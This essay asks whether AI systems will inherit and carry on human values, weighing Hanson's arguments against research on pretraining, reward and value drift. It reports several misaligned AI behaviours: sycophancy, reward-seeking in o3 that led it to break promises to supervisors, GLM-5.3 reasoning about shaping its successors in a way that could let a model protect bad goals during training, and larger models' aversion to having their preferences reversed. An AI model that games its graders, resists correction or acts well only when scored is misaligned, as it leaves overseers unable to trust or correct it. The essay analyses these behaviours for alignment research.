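A system can know about a value, or express it, without holding it. It knows about honesty if it can tell a lie from an honest mistake and explain why people resent lies. It expresses honesty if it says, when asked, that it would rather tell the truth. It acts on honesty under pressure if it tells the truth when a lie would please the user, finish the job or earn a better score. A con artist can understand trust and speak warmly of it while cheating people. A system has inherited a value only if it acts on it,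 but most measurements cover only what a system knows or says, because asking questions is easier than arranging real temptations.

### Pretraining text

A network gains its knowledge of human values during pretraining. It can't predict the next word of a love letter, a court judgment or a joke very well without picking up what the writer cared about, and after trillions of words it has learned a good deal about what almost everyone cares about. But pretraining works the same way on ransom notes and propaganda. It rewards accurate prediction whether the writer was kind or cruel, so the finished network can continue a text in either spirit. Children also hear about cruelty, but they aren't trained to imitate cruel people convincingly.

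Pretraining still affects later training. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines how a model's starting tendencies shape the reinforcement learning that follows, and describes rich-get-richer dynamics. A behaviour has to occur before training can reward it, so common behaviours can be rewarded more often than rare ones. If human text makes considerate answers common, later training has more chances to reward them.

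Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to find out whether models come out of all this with anything orderly enough to call values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models, asked which state each model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked repeatedly and swapped the order of the options to cancel any bias towards one letter. Then they fitted a statistical model in which each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

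P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If utilities fitted to some choices also predict others, the preferences hang together. They did, and more so in larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with the model preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*.

Larger models also had more similar utilities, even across different model families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause. If they are right, this gives Hanson some support, since the models' similarities come from a shared human source. But models with such similar political preferences can't carry on people's disagreements about politics. When the researchers tested the models on 150 American policy proposals and mapped the results, most models clustered tightly together, while politicians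 and party averages divided into left and right. The politicians' preferences came from a language model imitating them, so the comparison with humans is indirect.

Training also adds values. The researchers worked out exchange rates from models' choices between different quantities of different goods, and found that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny favouring one country's people over another's when asked directly. It is hard to imagine that anyone at OpenAI intended these rates, or that many of the people whose writing trained the model would endorse them. More reassuringly, larger models tended to rank outcomes that would give them coercive power low.

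A forced choice between "A" and "B" produces a number even when the model has no settled preference, so the exchange rates may be less reliable than they look. The free-form questions are better evidence. When the researchers asked, for example, which painting a model would save from a fire in a Boston museum, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that what models say is fairly consistent, but it doesn't show what they would do if saving the painting meant giving something up.

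### Human feedback and written principles

Reinforcement learning from people's ratings is the channel most like bringing up a child, because people approve of some conduct and disapprove of the rest. It passes on what a rater approves of at the moment of reading, which is only a small part of what the rater values. A rater who can't check a legal citation will tend to reward a confident tone, and one who enjoys compliments will tend to reward flattery. Models trained this way pick up a habit most parents would not want to teach, telling people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy.

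Under good conditions, reward can convey quite fine judgements. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) compares a simulated agent that learns from what humans reward with one that follows the best available fixed rule. The learner starts out worse, but its expected shortfall after *t* generations is roughly proportional to 1/*t*, even where people disagree about the right response. The fixed rule's shortfall never shrinks. In one simulation, the learner overtook the rule after about 1,260 generations, having met each situation about nine times. The result assumes that the environment stays the same and that situations recur. Some of the situations that matter most for succession, such as a chance to seize power irreversibly, may come only once.

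Companies also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic has a document for its Claude models that it calls a constitution. In a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. An AI then judges which answers fit the principles better, and that judgement serves as the reward. A document has advantages over a crowd of raters because outsiders can read it and argue with it, and because it can cover cases no rater has seen. But it leaves out whatever its writers cared about and could not put into words, which for most people is a lot, and the model interprets it using concepts it learned in pretraining.

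When OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026, it made faithfulness to human intent the document's foundation. This is much closer to alignment than to inheritance. An interpreter can faithfully convey a speaker's anger or affection without feeling either, and a model could likewise serve people's values for years without holding them. If those people then disappeared, it is unclear what the model would care about. Anyone who expects AI to carry on human values after humanity is gone needs it to hold some of those values itself.

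### What reward selects for

In much of today's reinforcement learning, an automatic check supplies the score instead of a person. The check transmits one thing, success at the task, but other traits can come along with it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which George Price developed to track how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. Let *s* be an answer's score on some trait, say 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it does not. Let *T* be the average score over all the model's answers, and let ω be the factor by which one training step changes an answer's probability. Then

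Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*) + E[ω Δ*s*].

The covariance is positive when answers with the trait become more likely. The remaining term accounts for changes in a given answer's score. It is zero for traits visible in the text, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

Suppose that a fifth of a model's answers are flattering, and that these are correct more often than the rest. A training step that rewards only correctness might make the flattering answers 1.2 times as likely. The other answers must then become 0.95 times as likely for the probabilities to sum to one. The covariance between flattery and these multipliers is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, so flattery rises from 20% to 24% of answers, though nobody rewarded it. Soubki and colleagues compare the effect to the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959. He selected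 only for tameness, but within a few generations he had foxes with floppy ears and spotted coats.

To test the idea, they trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer from "another person", and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestions were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The researchers then tested the models with suggestions that were always wrong. Models trained with suggestions that were right only 10% or 25% of the time ignored them. At 50%, one of three runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion, as did two of three runs at 75% and two of three at 90%. A model trained without suggestions got 99% of the test questions right when it saw them without hints, so it was able to do the arithmetic.

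The reward in this experiment was sound. It was given for correct answers and never for deference, yet some models learned to defer anyway, while others trained with the same recipe did not. The equation accounted for the changes very closely after training, but it can't yet predict how a training run will turn out. It also implies that selection can't amplify a trait that appears in none of a model's answers, which is another reason the starting point matters.

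More worrying, models may learn to pursue the score itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it forms beliefs about its grader, the process that scores it, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to detect because it behaves the same way as an honest model as long as the grader rewards honesty.

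The researchers got around this by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on different invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other read the reverse. Then they gave both copies a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model cares about the promise, both copies should behave much the same.

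They ran the test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty. A late version did so 87% and 9% of the time. The model had become more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted, although the fall from 24% to 9% would, on its own, have looked like growing honesty. Across 14 coding tests, the models' tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also trended upwards during training, while their leanings between other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

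This finding is a problem for Hanson, who reassures Quillette readers that developers monitor and test AI agents frequently and in great detail to check that they behave well. Such tests are much less reassuring about a system that has learned to behave well because it is being scored. But when vigji (2026) tried to replicate the finding in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

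One possible reason is the variety of training tasks. Finding out what the grader wants helps in nearly all of them, while keeping promises to supervisors helps in only a few. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy mathematical model, in which reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still come to dominate if the training tasks are diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on several training pipelines. Such measurements could help settle whether variety matters as much as the toy model suggests. Nobody has shown that variety explains the difference between o3 and Olmo. If the toy model is right, though, the broad training that makes a system capable enough to succeed us also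 weakens the influence of any particular human value on its behavior.

### Traits that pass between models

Hanson's second prediction is that AIs will endow their own successors. Developers already make heavy use of one way this can happen, which is training new models on examples written by existing ones. They choose these examples for some useful quality, such as clear explanations, but the new model may also learn traits they did not select for.

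The best-known evidence that one AI system can pass a preference to another is *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025). Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest, without mentioning cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the cat. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect vanished when teacher and student did not start from the same base model, so the preference passes between related models rather than to any model trained on the numbers.

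The effect is also fragile. Researchers often train a small add-on to a model instead of the whole model, a method called LoRA, and Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on the size of that add-on. A love of cats passed best at one size and a love of eagles at a size eight times larger, while a love of dolphins did not pass at all. When they trained the whole network, the effect disappeared. The surrounding text also mattered, as one student model named wolves in 50% of its answers when its instructions began with the same words as in training, and in 13% when the researchers left those words out. These results come from open models. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, whose training methods outsiders can't inspect, so it may be less fragile there.

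A trait can change as it passes from one system to another. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) used teachers with closely related preferences, for red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion. Early in training, students shifted towards the whole group of colours. Later, a neighbouring colour could permanently replace the one the teacher preferred. Such a change would matter more with human values, many of which have close neighbours that we would not want in their place. No one has yet run the experiment with values, but a student that learned niceness instead of kindness, or obedience instead of loyalty, might pass most casual tests.

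Together, these studies support part of Hanson's prediction, since traits do pass from one AI to another, sometimes when nobody intends it. But love and liberty would have to pass on in the same way as a fondness for wolves, and the studies provide no evidence that good traits pass on more reliably than others.

An AI might also pass on its values deliberately. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report coming across transcripts of ordinary tests in which GLM-5.3 reasoned about its successors, though the tests didn't mention training or future models. The model sometimes considered that its outputs might become training material and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It also sometimes considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations. In these examples, it seemed to believe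 that its developers intended the goals it was protecting.

This is the closest yet to the AI that Hanson describes, one that takes some care over what it passes on. Unfortunately, the same reasoning would work equally well for a model with bad goals, which could behave well during training to keep those goals from being changed. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning, which would mean that the model came to think about its successors by first learning to think about its graders.

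### Compounding loss and correction

Small losses add up over many generations. Suppose each generation of AI keeps a fixed share, *q*, of the previous generation's value profile, meaning what that generation cares about and how much. After *n* generations, *qⁿ* of the original profile remains. After 20 generations, that is only 36% if *q* is 95%, and 82% if *q* is 99%.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) counts one cycle of training and deployment as an AI generation and estimates that each lasts three months to a year. At that rate, twenty AI generations would take 5 to 20 years, and 25 to 120 would fit into a single human generation.

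| Share kept each generation | After 20 generations | After 25 | After 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 28% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 82% | 78% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 98% | 89% |

No one has measured *q*, and a single number probably could not describe it, because losses might be heavy at first and then level off, or affect some values and not others. How far human values drift over the same period is a separate question. The table does show that the claim requires very high fidelity, since even a process that is 99% faithful could lose most of the inheritance within one human generation.

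The calculation also assumes that each system learns only from the one before, which is false at present. Developers pretrain each new model on human text, so it is more like a scribe copying the original manuscript than one copying another scribe's copy. This is probably the best argument that values will last, and Hanson doesn't use it. Its strength depends on human text remaining a large part of the training data as AI-written material grows.

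Sutton expects that to end. In February 2026, he gave a talk, *The future of AI* (2026), at the opening of a programme on AI for science at the University of California, Los Angeles. According to its abstract, learning from experience will make AI much more powerful than learning from human data does, because the AI can keep learning new things. A system of this kind acts, observes what follows and adjusts. If it operated among people, it could learn a lot about them, but it would learn this as facts about its surroundings, useful for getting whatever its reward signal measures. Any human values it inherited would then have to come almost entirely through the reward, and training on rewards has taught some models to obey wrong suggestions and others to please their graders.

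Correction can change the picture a great deal. Suppose that each generation keeps 95% of what the last one had, and that developers then restore a fraction *k* of whatever is missing from the original profile. If *v* is the share present in one generation, the next has

*v*′ = 0.95*v* + *k*(1 − 0.95*v*),

and over time the share settles at *k* / (1 − 0.95(1 − *k*)). Restoring half of what is missing holds it at about 95%. Restoring only a tenth still holds it at 69%, where without correction it would go on falling towards zero. Even rather poor correction is worth a lot if it happens every time.

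Developers have to compare the system with something outside the line of AIs, such as living people. If they check each model only against the one before, every comparison looks fine while the whole line drifts. They can also restore only what they notice. If their checks cover half the value profile and restore half the losses there, the checked half stays near 95% intact, but the unchecked half drops to 36% after 20 generations, for an average of about 66%. The system would still look healthy, because most of the losses would be in the half that nobody measured.

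There is some evidence that developers can correct a model's values. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model towards the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members they modelled on American census data. The model's political bias fell, including in situations not seen in training. Because the assembly was simulated, the source of the correction was itself partly artificial. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for any unwanted trait from the reward, which works if someone has thought to look for that trait. They also tracked 15 features inside a small model during training, and their estimates of the change at each step correlated at 0.98 with the changes they observed. Monitoring a model's internal features might help with systems that have learned to look good on tests, although the internal pattern that represents a trait can shift during training.

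Later systems may be less open to correction. When Mazeika and colleagues tested models on outcomes in which the models' own preferences would be reversed, larger models were more averse to severe reversals. The researchers stress that this does not show that current models resist such changes. It would still be a problem if models held their values more firmly as those values drifted further from ours.

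### Constitutions that evolve by selection

Moravec considered how values might last without anyone to correct them. In the future he described in 1994, robot companies on Earth have human law built into their characters, and voters keep it up to date. Companies that end up in space without a parent firm on Earth seldom meet situations where those laws apply, and the laws lose their significance as the companies redesign themselves without human voters. He still expected some values to last, because even a superintelligence can see only a little way ahead and has to rely on principles that have worked before. He supposed that each mind would keep these principles in a constitution that it deliberately did not question, while freely changing the rest of its design. Now and then a constitution would change slightly, or one mind would borrow part of another's. Minds with better constitutions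 would become more common, and those with bad ones would die out.

In the table's terms, Moravec assumed a very high *q* and selection in favour of decency. He argues that minds that live for a very long time and can remember billions of others will know who cheats, so the trustworthy will get the best partners. This is plausible, but it gives minds a reason to be decent only to those whose good opinion is useful to them. In the same article, he expects minds that fall behind their neighbours to be "eaten", with their materials and useful thoughts put to another's purposes. He says this may be the routine fate of humans who stay too long on Earth before joining the others in space. Machines that are scrupulously honest with one another could still treat humans this way.

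Lo and Zhao work out when selection would favour behaviour that benefits people. In their model, each AI instance either spends a fraction *c* of its resources on a service to humans or spends everything on making more copies of itself. With probability *p* in each generation, a shock such as a shared software failure hits every instance of a lineage, and the survivors need to be restored. Humans try to restore the instances that helped them, and *s* is the probability that they judge an instance correctly. The lineage can also restore itself to some extent. Helping people gives a lineage an advantage only if people single out the helpful for reward, because rival lineages that contributed nothing also benefit when humanity becomes richer.

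If people also reward helpful instances in normal times, generously and accurately enough to offset what the instances lose by helping, selection favours helping all the time. Lo and Zhao point out that this condition resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, by which evolution favours helping when relatedness times benefit exceeds cost. In their version, the accuracy of people's rewards takes the place of relatedness, so the condition does not depend on kinship between humans and AI.

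If people offer only restoration after a shock, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(*h*ₐ/*h*ₕ)/(2*s* − 1),

with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. Here *h*ₐ is the lineage's capacity to restore itself and *h*ₕ is the human capacity to restore it. Say that shocks come in 2% of generations and that helping costs a tenth of an instance's resources. If people judge perfectly and the lineage can't restore itself, selection favours helping 20% of the time. If people are right 90% of the time, the figure falls to about 8%, and below about 86% accuracy it is zero.

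People may also stop judging, since it takes effort and people benefit whether or not they do it themselves. Even a positive share may be too small for humanity to survive, although that part of the model assumes that self-directed AI activity harms people. The model also assumes that AI policies are heritable enough for natural selection to act on them, and Rainey doubts that this is true of present systems.

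Self-reliance has the clearest effect. In this example, selection stops favouring any help to humans once a lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as humans can restore it, even if people judge perfectly. Moravec's orphaned space companies, which build and repair themselves far from Earth, are well past that point.

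## Whether human descendants would change as much

Robin Hanson responds to doubts that AI will carry on human values by arguing that our biological descendants would not carry them on either. He concludes that someone who accepts strange values in a great-grandchild has no good reason to be horrified by them in a machine.

Hanson has compared AI with a rising generation for many years. *2012 Robin Hanson comment on intelligence explosion evidence*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes him placing AI among "future intergenerational conflicts". *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes another comparison, with fears of admitting too many immigrants or of giving the young too much freedom to question tradition. He made the case most compactly in April 2023, in a blog post called *AI fear is mostly fear of future*. In outline, it runs:

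1. Humans are culturally very plastic, so people with much the same biology can grow up with very different values.
2. Over the last 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at rates that roughly tracked technological and economic change.
3. Those rates will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.
4. Our descendants will therefore soon have values, beliefs and habits very unlike ours, even without AI.
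5. If this happens soon enough, they will live alongside us, have more power than we do and come into conflict with us.
6. That is close to what people fear from AI, so most fear of AI is fear of the future.

Hanson's readers worried most about a single AI system that rapidly improves itself, conquers everything and kills us. He concedes that this system would differ from human descendants in changing faster than he finds plausible, and that a lone system would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans. The remaining difference is that these descendants come from metal and mathematics instead of sex and parenting, and he asks whether that can matter so much.

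*Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Frank Lantz, paraphrases three debates in which Hanson defended the argument. When the writer Zvi Mowshowitz asked what had changed since ancient times, Hanson said that people had stopped worshipping the old gods, honouring their family lines and deferring to their elders, and now cared more about romance than family duty. He illustrated the acceleration with the world economy, which he said now doubles about every 15 years. A few hundred years ago it took a thousand years to double, and 20,000 years ago it took 250,000 years.

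That record makes further acceleration believable, but a fiftyfold rise is harder to believe without advanced AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Hanson that he could hardly imagine technology advancing without ever moving towards it. Hanson's usual alternative is emulations, or uploaded minds, which he also expects to grow strange. But his comparison is reassuring because it involves ordinary human generations, and a civilisation of emulations is hardly that. If people build neither AI nor emulations, something else has to speed up the economy, or the strange descendants may be many centuries away.

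### The charge of "othering"

In his 2023 Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of "othering" AIs, which means marking out a group for suspicion, exclusion or domination because its members seem dangerously different. He writes that most people say they disapprove of doing this to other humans, and even to animals, but that doing it to AIs is becoming respectable.

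In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's charge against people who worry about AI. They fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill people, overthrow governments and seize property. They also expect AIs' values to leave the future nearly worthless. Hanson denies that AIs would be worse than future humans in either respect. If he is right, the extra fear is an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

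Carlsmith replies that the charge of speciesism mostly doesn't apply to the people most worried about AI, who are generally willing to care about the welfare of digital minds and don't mind that they run on silicon. He adds that some differences deserve fear. If Bob, unlike you, enjoys murder, you may reasonably try to stop him from getting power. Everyone also draws lines somewhere, since we think it is fine to own a laptop but monstrous to own a slave. Whether fear of AI is prejudice therefore depends on whether AIs would be more dangerous.

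Hanson trusts law to prevent violence. He points out that working adults could together kill all the retired people and take their savings. He thinks they refrain mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, and because one such attack might lead to another in which they are the victims. AIs living under the same laws would have the same reasons to refrain. But retired people are an unusually safe minority. Nearly every worker expects to become one, and many have parents who already are, whereas no AI expects to become human. Carlsmith doubts that laws protecting humans would remain effective once AIs held most of the hard power. Aaronson raised a similar worry with Hanson, saying that a Jewish family thinking of moving back to Europe in the 1930s would have needed to consider a country's culture as well as its laws.

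A reader who replied to Carlsmith defended another part of Hanson's view, arguing that clever people could gang up on everyone else but don't, because they have little in common besides being clever. AIs might be just as divided, and an AI would risk exposure each time it proposed a revolt to another. This makes a coordinated uprising less likely, but it gives less protection against losing out to several rivals at once, as the peoples of the Americas did to European empires that were often at war with one another.

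### What keeps values from wandering

Hanson noticed that most people who answered his April post trusted human descendants to share more of our values than AI would, but couldn't explain why. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers an explanation. He thinks human biology creates at least very strong biases towards certain values, and AI systems need not have those biases. A society can teach its children to admire warriors or monks, but they are still born with a capacity for pain, hunger, attachment and jealousy.

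*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that evolution gave humans inherent values, while current AI systems have only "acquired preferences", which they learn from outside and apply when the context calls for them. If so, AIs begin further from us than any human child does. Hanson would answer that children acquire values from outside too. According to Lantz, he told the AI researcher Katja Grace that adults pressure the young to act as if they shared adult values, and that eventually the young do share them. This describes fairly well how people acquire their manners, their politics and often their religion, but not how they come to dislike being burned.

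Hanson's better reply is that biology keeps values stable only as long as people don't alter it. In a passage that Garfinkel quotes, Hanson notes that genetic engineering will allow more changes to humans, and that brain emulations might be altered directly. Given enough time, human descendants might remove the biological limits on how much their values change.

He also expects some values to last in both humans and machines. He told Aaronson that laughter, anger, love, law and markets exist because they are useful, and that some version of each should therefore persist. If usefulness keeps values stable, human descendants lose most of their advantage over AIs. But these things are useful for different reasons. Law and markets help any agents that compete for scarce resources. Love is useful at least partly because it helps creatures care for young that are helpless for years. Software that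 can copy itself in seconds has no such young, so an AI civilisation might well keep law and markets without keeping love.

### An illustrative model

A toy model can show which facts would settle the dispute, though none of its numbers comes from data. It treats a society's values as a point in a space of possible values, with our own values at the origin, and each generation moves the point one unit in a random direction. The steps partly cancel out, so the typical (root-mean-square) distance from the origin after *n* generations is √*n*, or 10 after 100 generations.

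Now suppose that something, such as biology, first pulls each generation 10% of the way back towards the origin. If *d* is the typical distance in one generation, the next has

*d*′² = (0.9*d*)² + 1,

and *d* settles at √(1/0.19), or about 2.3. The values keep moving but never get far away.

An initial gap of 5 units represents the claim that AIs start further from us. There might then be no pull on their values, a pull towards human values, or a pull towards their starting point.

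| Whose values | Starting gap | Pull of 10% per generation | After 4 generations | After 25 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human descendants | 0 | None | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Human descendants | 0 | Towards our values | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| AI | 5 | None | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.2 |
| AI | 5 | Towards our values | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| AI | 5 | Towards its own starting point | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

If nothing limits how far either population's values drift, Hanson is nearly right about the long run, because after 100 generations the AIs are only slightly further from our values than the humans are. If biology limits the drift in human values but nothing limits it in the AIs, the AIs end up almost five times as far away as the humans. If the same pull towards our values acts on both, the starting gap almost vanishes by the 25th generation. If the AIs are instead pulled towards their own starting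 point, the gap is permanent. The results also depend on the size of each step and the number of steps per year.

Direct measurements of how much values change are scarce. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports one for AI, but over conversations instead of generations. Language models played personas with particular values, and the researchers compared each persona's position in its first two conversations with its position over the whole history. By a strict criterion, 1.9% of the personas drifted when GPT-4o played them and 6.4% when a small model, Gemma-4-E4B, did. The researchers compare this to the stability of people's values in long-term studies, but they don't claim that their simulation reproduces how human values change. Repeated interactions also distorted the intended mix of values across the whole population, even where few individuals seemed to drift. A society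 of AIs may therefore still move away from the values its makers intended, even if each AI changes only a little.

The toy model also assumes that the pull is always towards the same place. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) drop that assumption in a fuller model of people who each have a personal AI assistant. A person's values shift a little at random and move towards both the average of their neighbours' values and whatever values suit current conditions. Those conditions drift and sometimes jump. The assistant keeps a record of what its user has valued in the past and draws the user back towards it.

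A pull towards the values best suited to current conditions keeps our descendants' values near ours only if the best-suited values stay the same. Suppose that in the toy model they move 0.3 units in a steady direction each generation, and that the 10% pull is towards them. A society then follows about three units behind, and after 100 generations it is about 27 units from where it began, much further than if it had wandered at random. This is close to Hanson's own picture, since his most confident prediction, according to Lantz, is that our descendants will be adapted to their circumstances.

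Tomašev and colleagues also find that a strongly aligned assistant can hold people to values that no longer suit their world, which they call value lock-in, and they favour assistants that adapt more readily. If they are right, human descendants who live with AI could change less than those who live without it. Hanson's comparison depends on the descendants we would have had without AI, whom nobody will ever observe.

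Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could instead weaken the pull towards human interests. In their view, economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they needed people to function. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less need of its citizens, and a company whose workers and customers are mostly AIs has less reason to provide what humans want. This could happen without any AI rebelling. The weakening would affect human descendants and AIs alike, but replacing people with AI would cause it.

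### Speed and the chance to respond

In the model, change depends on the number of generations, and AI generations are much shorter than human ones. Lo and Zhao estimate that at least 25 AI generations fit into one human generation. At that rate, four human generations last as long as 100 AI generations, so without any pull, the humans have moved 2 units by the time the AIs are 11.2 units away. Aaronson told Hanson that people could accept a change of 1% per generation even if it eventually led somewhere very different, but that an abrupt takeover would give them much less chance to influence what replaced them.

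Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, answers that he isn't sure why he should care about clock time rather than the rate at which "key creatures" experience events. If AIs live through a thousand years' worth of events in a decade, then by this measure they drift no faster than we do, although humans living through that decade still experience only ten years. Much depends on who the key creatures are. When Hanson told Mowshowitz that change won't outrun our ability to adapt, Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, and Hanson said whoever dominates the economy.

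People respond to changes they dislike by arguing with their children, voting, suing, founding schools and moving away, and most of these responses take years. If values drift slowly, people have time to find out that a change was a mistake and undo some of it, but fast drift may be over before the first lawsuit is decided. Hanson concedes some of this in his April post. He hopes older minds might retire peacefully and live off their investments, but says this is far from assured if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would at current rates.

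Lantz suggests that many worried people fear catastrophes that would leave a civilisation permanently stuck, rather than gradual drift. He compares these catastrophes to rocks in front of a canoe, as opposed to distant shores, and argues that we should keep steering around the rocks even if we don't know where the river leads. He adds that Hanson fears one such outcome himself, a world government that forbids expansion into space.

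### Change that people would endorse

Hanson often asks his critics to think about their ancestors. Many ancient people would have disliked our world, and we are glad they couldn't prevent it, so he thinks we should give the same freedom to those who come after us.

Carlsmith argues that our being glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like themselves doesn't show that they were right not to. Almost everyone is glad that events produced someone with their values rather than someone with different ones. If we carelessly created beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they too would be glad that we hadn't interfered. He proposes asking instead whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they hadn't made us more like themselves. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery. If he would have come to agree with us once he understood why it is wrong, then preventing its abolition would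 have been a mistake by his own standards.

Mowshowitz expects that most people from the past would pass this test. He thinks that after the first shock they would approve of our longer lives and better houses and, on reflection, of most of our values. Hanson is less sure. He thinks that argument has played a small part in changing values, and that customs change when circumstances do and most people go along with them. Carlsmith points out that if the Greeks would be horrified by us even after full reflection, and we should expect to stand in the same relation to our own descendants, then we should expect to be horrified by them even after full reflection, which hardly seems reassuring.

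Hanson may well be right about what causes values to change, but the cause of a change doesn't determine whether people would endorse it. A family might buy a washing machine only to save time, but it could free the wife to do paid work and lead to a more equal marriage that both partners prefer. They can approve of that change wholeheartedly even though no one argued them into it. Likewise, if we would come to approve of an AI civilisation's values once we understood them, its strangeness isn't a strong objection. Approval is a better test than getting used to something, since people also get used to living under dictators.

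Grace suggested that deep values, such as happiness, have changed much less than the means of pursuing them. Hanson replied that he could find no principled place to draw the line between the two. Someone might not mind losing a song as long as hip hop lasted, or losing hip hop as long as music did, or even losing music as long as people enjoyed something equally difficult and expressive. This is a problem for anyone who wants to write down exactly what a successor must preserve. But some cases can be clearly outside a vague boundary, as green is clearly neither red nor orange. Grace could say with some confidence that a world where nothing happens except a number growing in a ledger would contain nothing she cares about.

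### When both futures are bad

In his interview with Sutton, Patel asked him to set AI aside and consider a later generation of humans, more numerous and more capable than we are. Sutton wondered whether he meant something like *Homo sapiens* following the Neanderthals. Patel instead gave the example of a future generation of Nazis, who would be as human as we are.

Sutton answered that most people have no influence over who controls atom bombs or governments anyway. He said that how people feel about change depends largely on how good they think the present is, and he thinks it is pretty bad. Patel replied that someone in Russia in the early 1900s could have agreed that the tsar was failing and still wanted to know what kind of change was being proposed before supporting it.

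The example is consistent with most of what Hanson wants to show, that human descendants might turn out terribly, but it is a reason to worry more about humans rather than less about AI. The Allies acted on this kind of worry after 1945, when they dismissed Nazi teachers and replaced textbooks in Germany so that children would not grow up with the regime's values. Few people now think this wronged the children.

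Hanson uses the same parity to attack Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that we can learn little from an AI's training about what it will want once it is powerful. He says that their reasoning proves "way too much", because it would apply to any descendants changed by selection or training, including biological ones, and so would imply that we should prevent them all. He also doubts their premises, since he thinks joy is probably common among minds and that people may have a long time to reward good behaviour. These doubts are separate from the parity argument and help him more, because the parity argument works only if the conclusion about human descendants is false. If human descendants would kill us and create a worthless future, it would be sensible to try to prevent that.

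Carlsmith concludes, somewhat reluctantly, that if future humans would drift until their world was worthless by our standards, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to exert more control over it. He would still leave people room for moral progress rather than fix today's opinions forever. He also distinguishes influencing who comes to exist from brainwashing. If a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, and you divert it to one that will create Bill, you haven't done anything to Sally's mind. He adds that training a present-day AI is less innocent, because developers reshape a system that already exists. He remains uncomfortable with people deciding what all later minds should be like, and credits Hanson with noticing the problem.

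Hanson's best argument against control is that stopping values from drifting everywhere would require something like a world government, which humanity has little experience of running and which could do enormous harm. He fears that such a government would forbid settlement of other stars, because settlers would escape its control, and that civilisation would then slowly decay at home. Given that choice, he prefers very strange descendants. Someone who shares his fear of world government can still ask a few AI companies to take more care over what they train, because that requires much less power over the future than the control he describes.

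Garfinkel questions whether people have ever had the control that they fear losing to AI. Over the past ten thousand years, nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that states, slavery, epidemics and stricter hierarchies would follow. He thinks these changes came mainly from technology and economics, with values changing as a result. He writes that no generation really gets to choose the future as long as there is strong competition or a lot of random drift.

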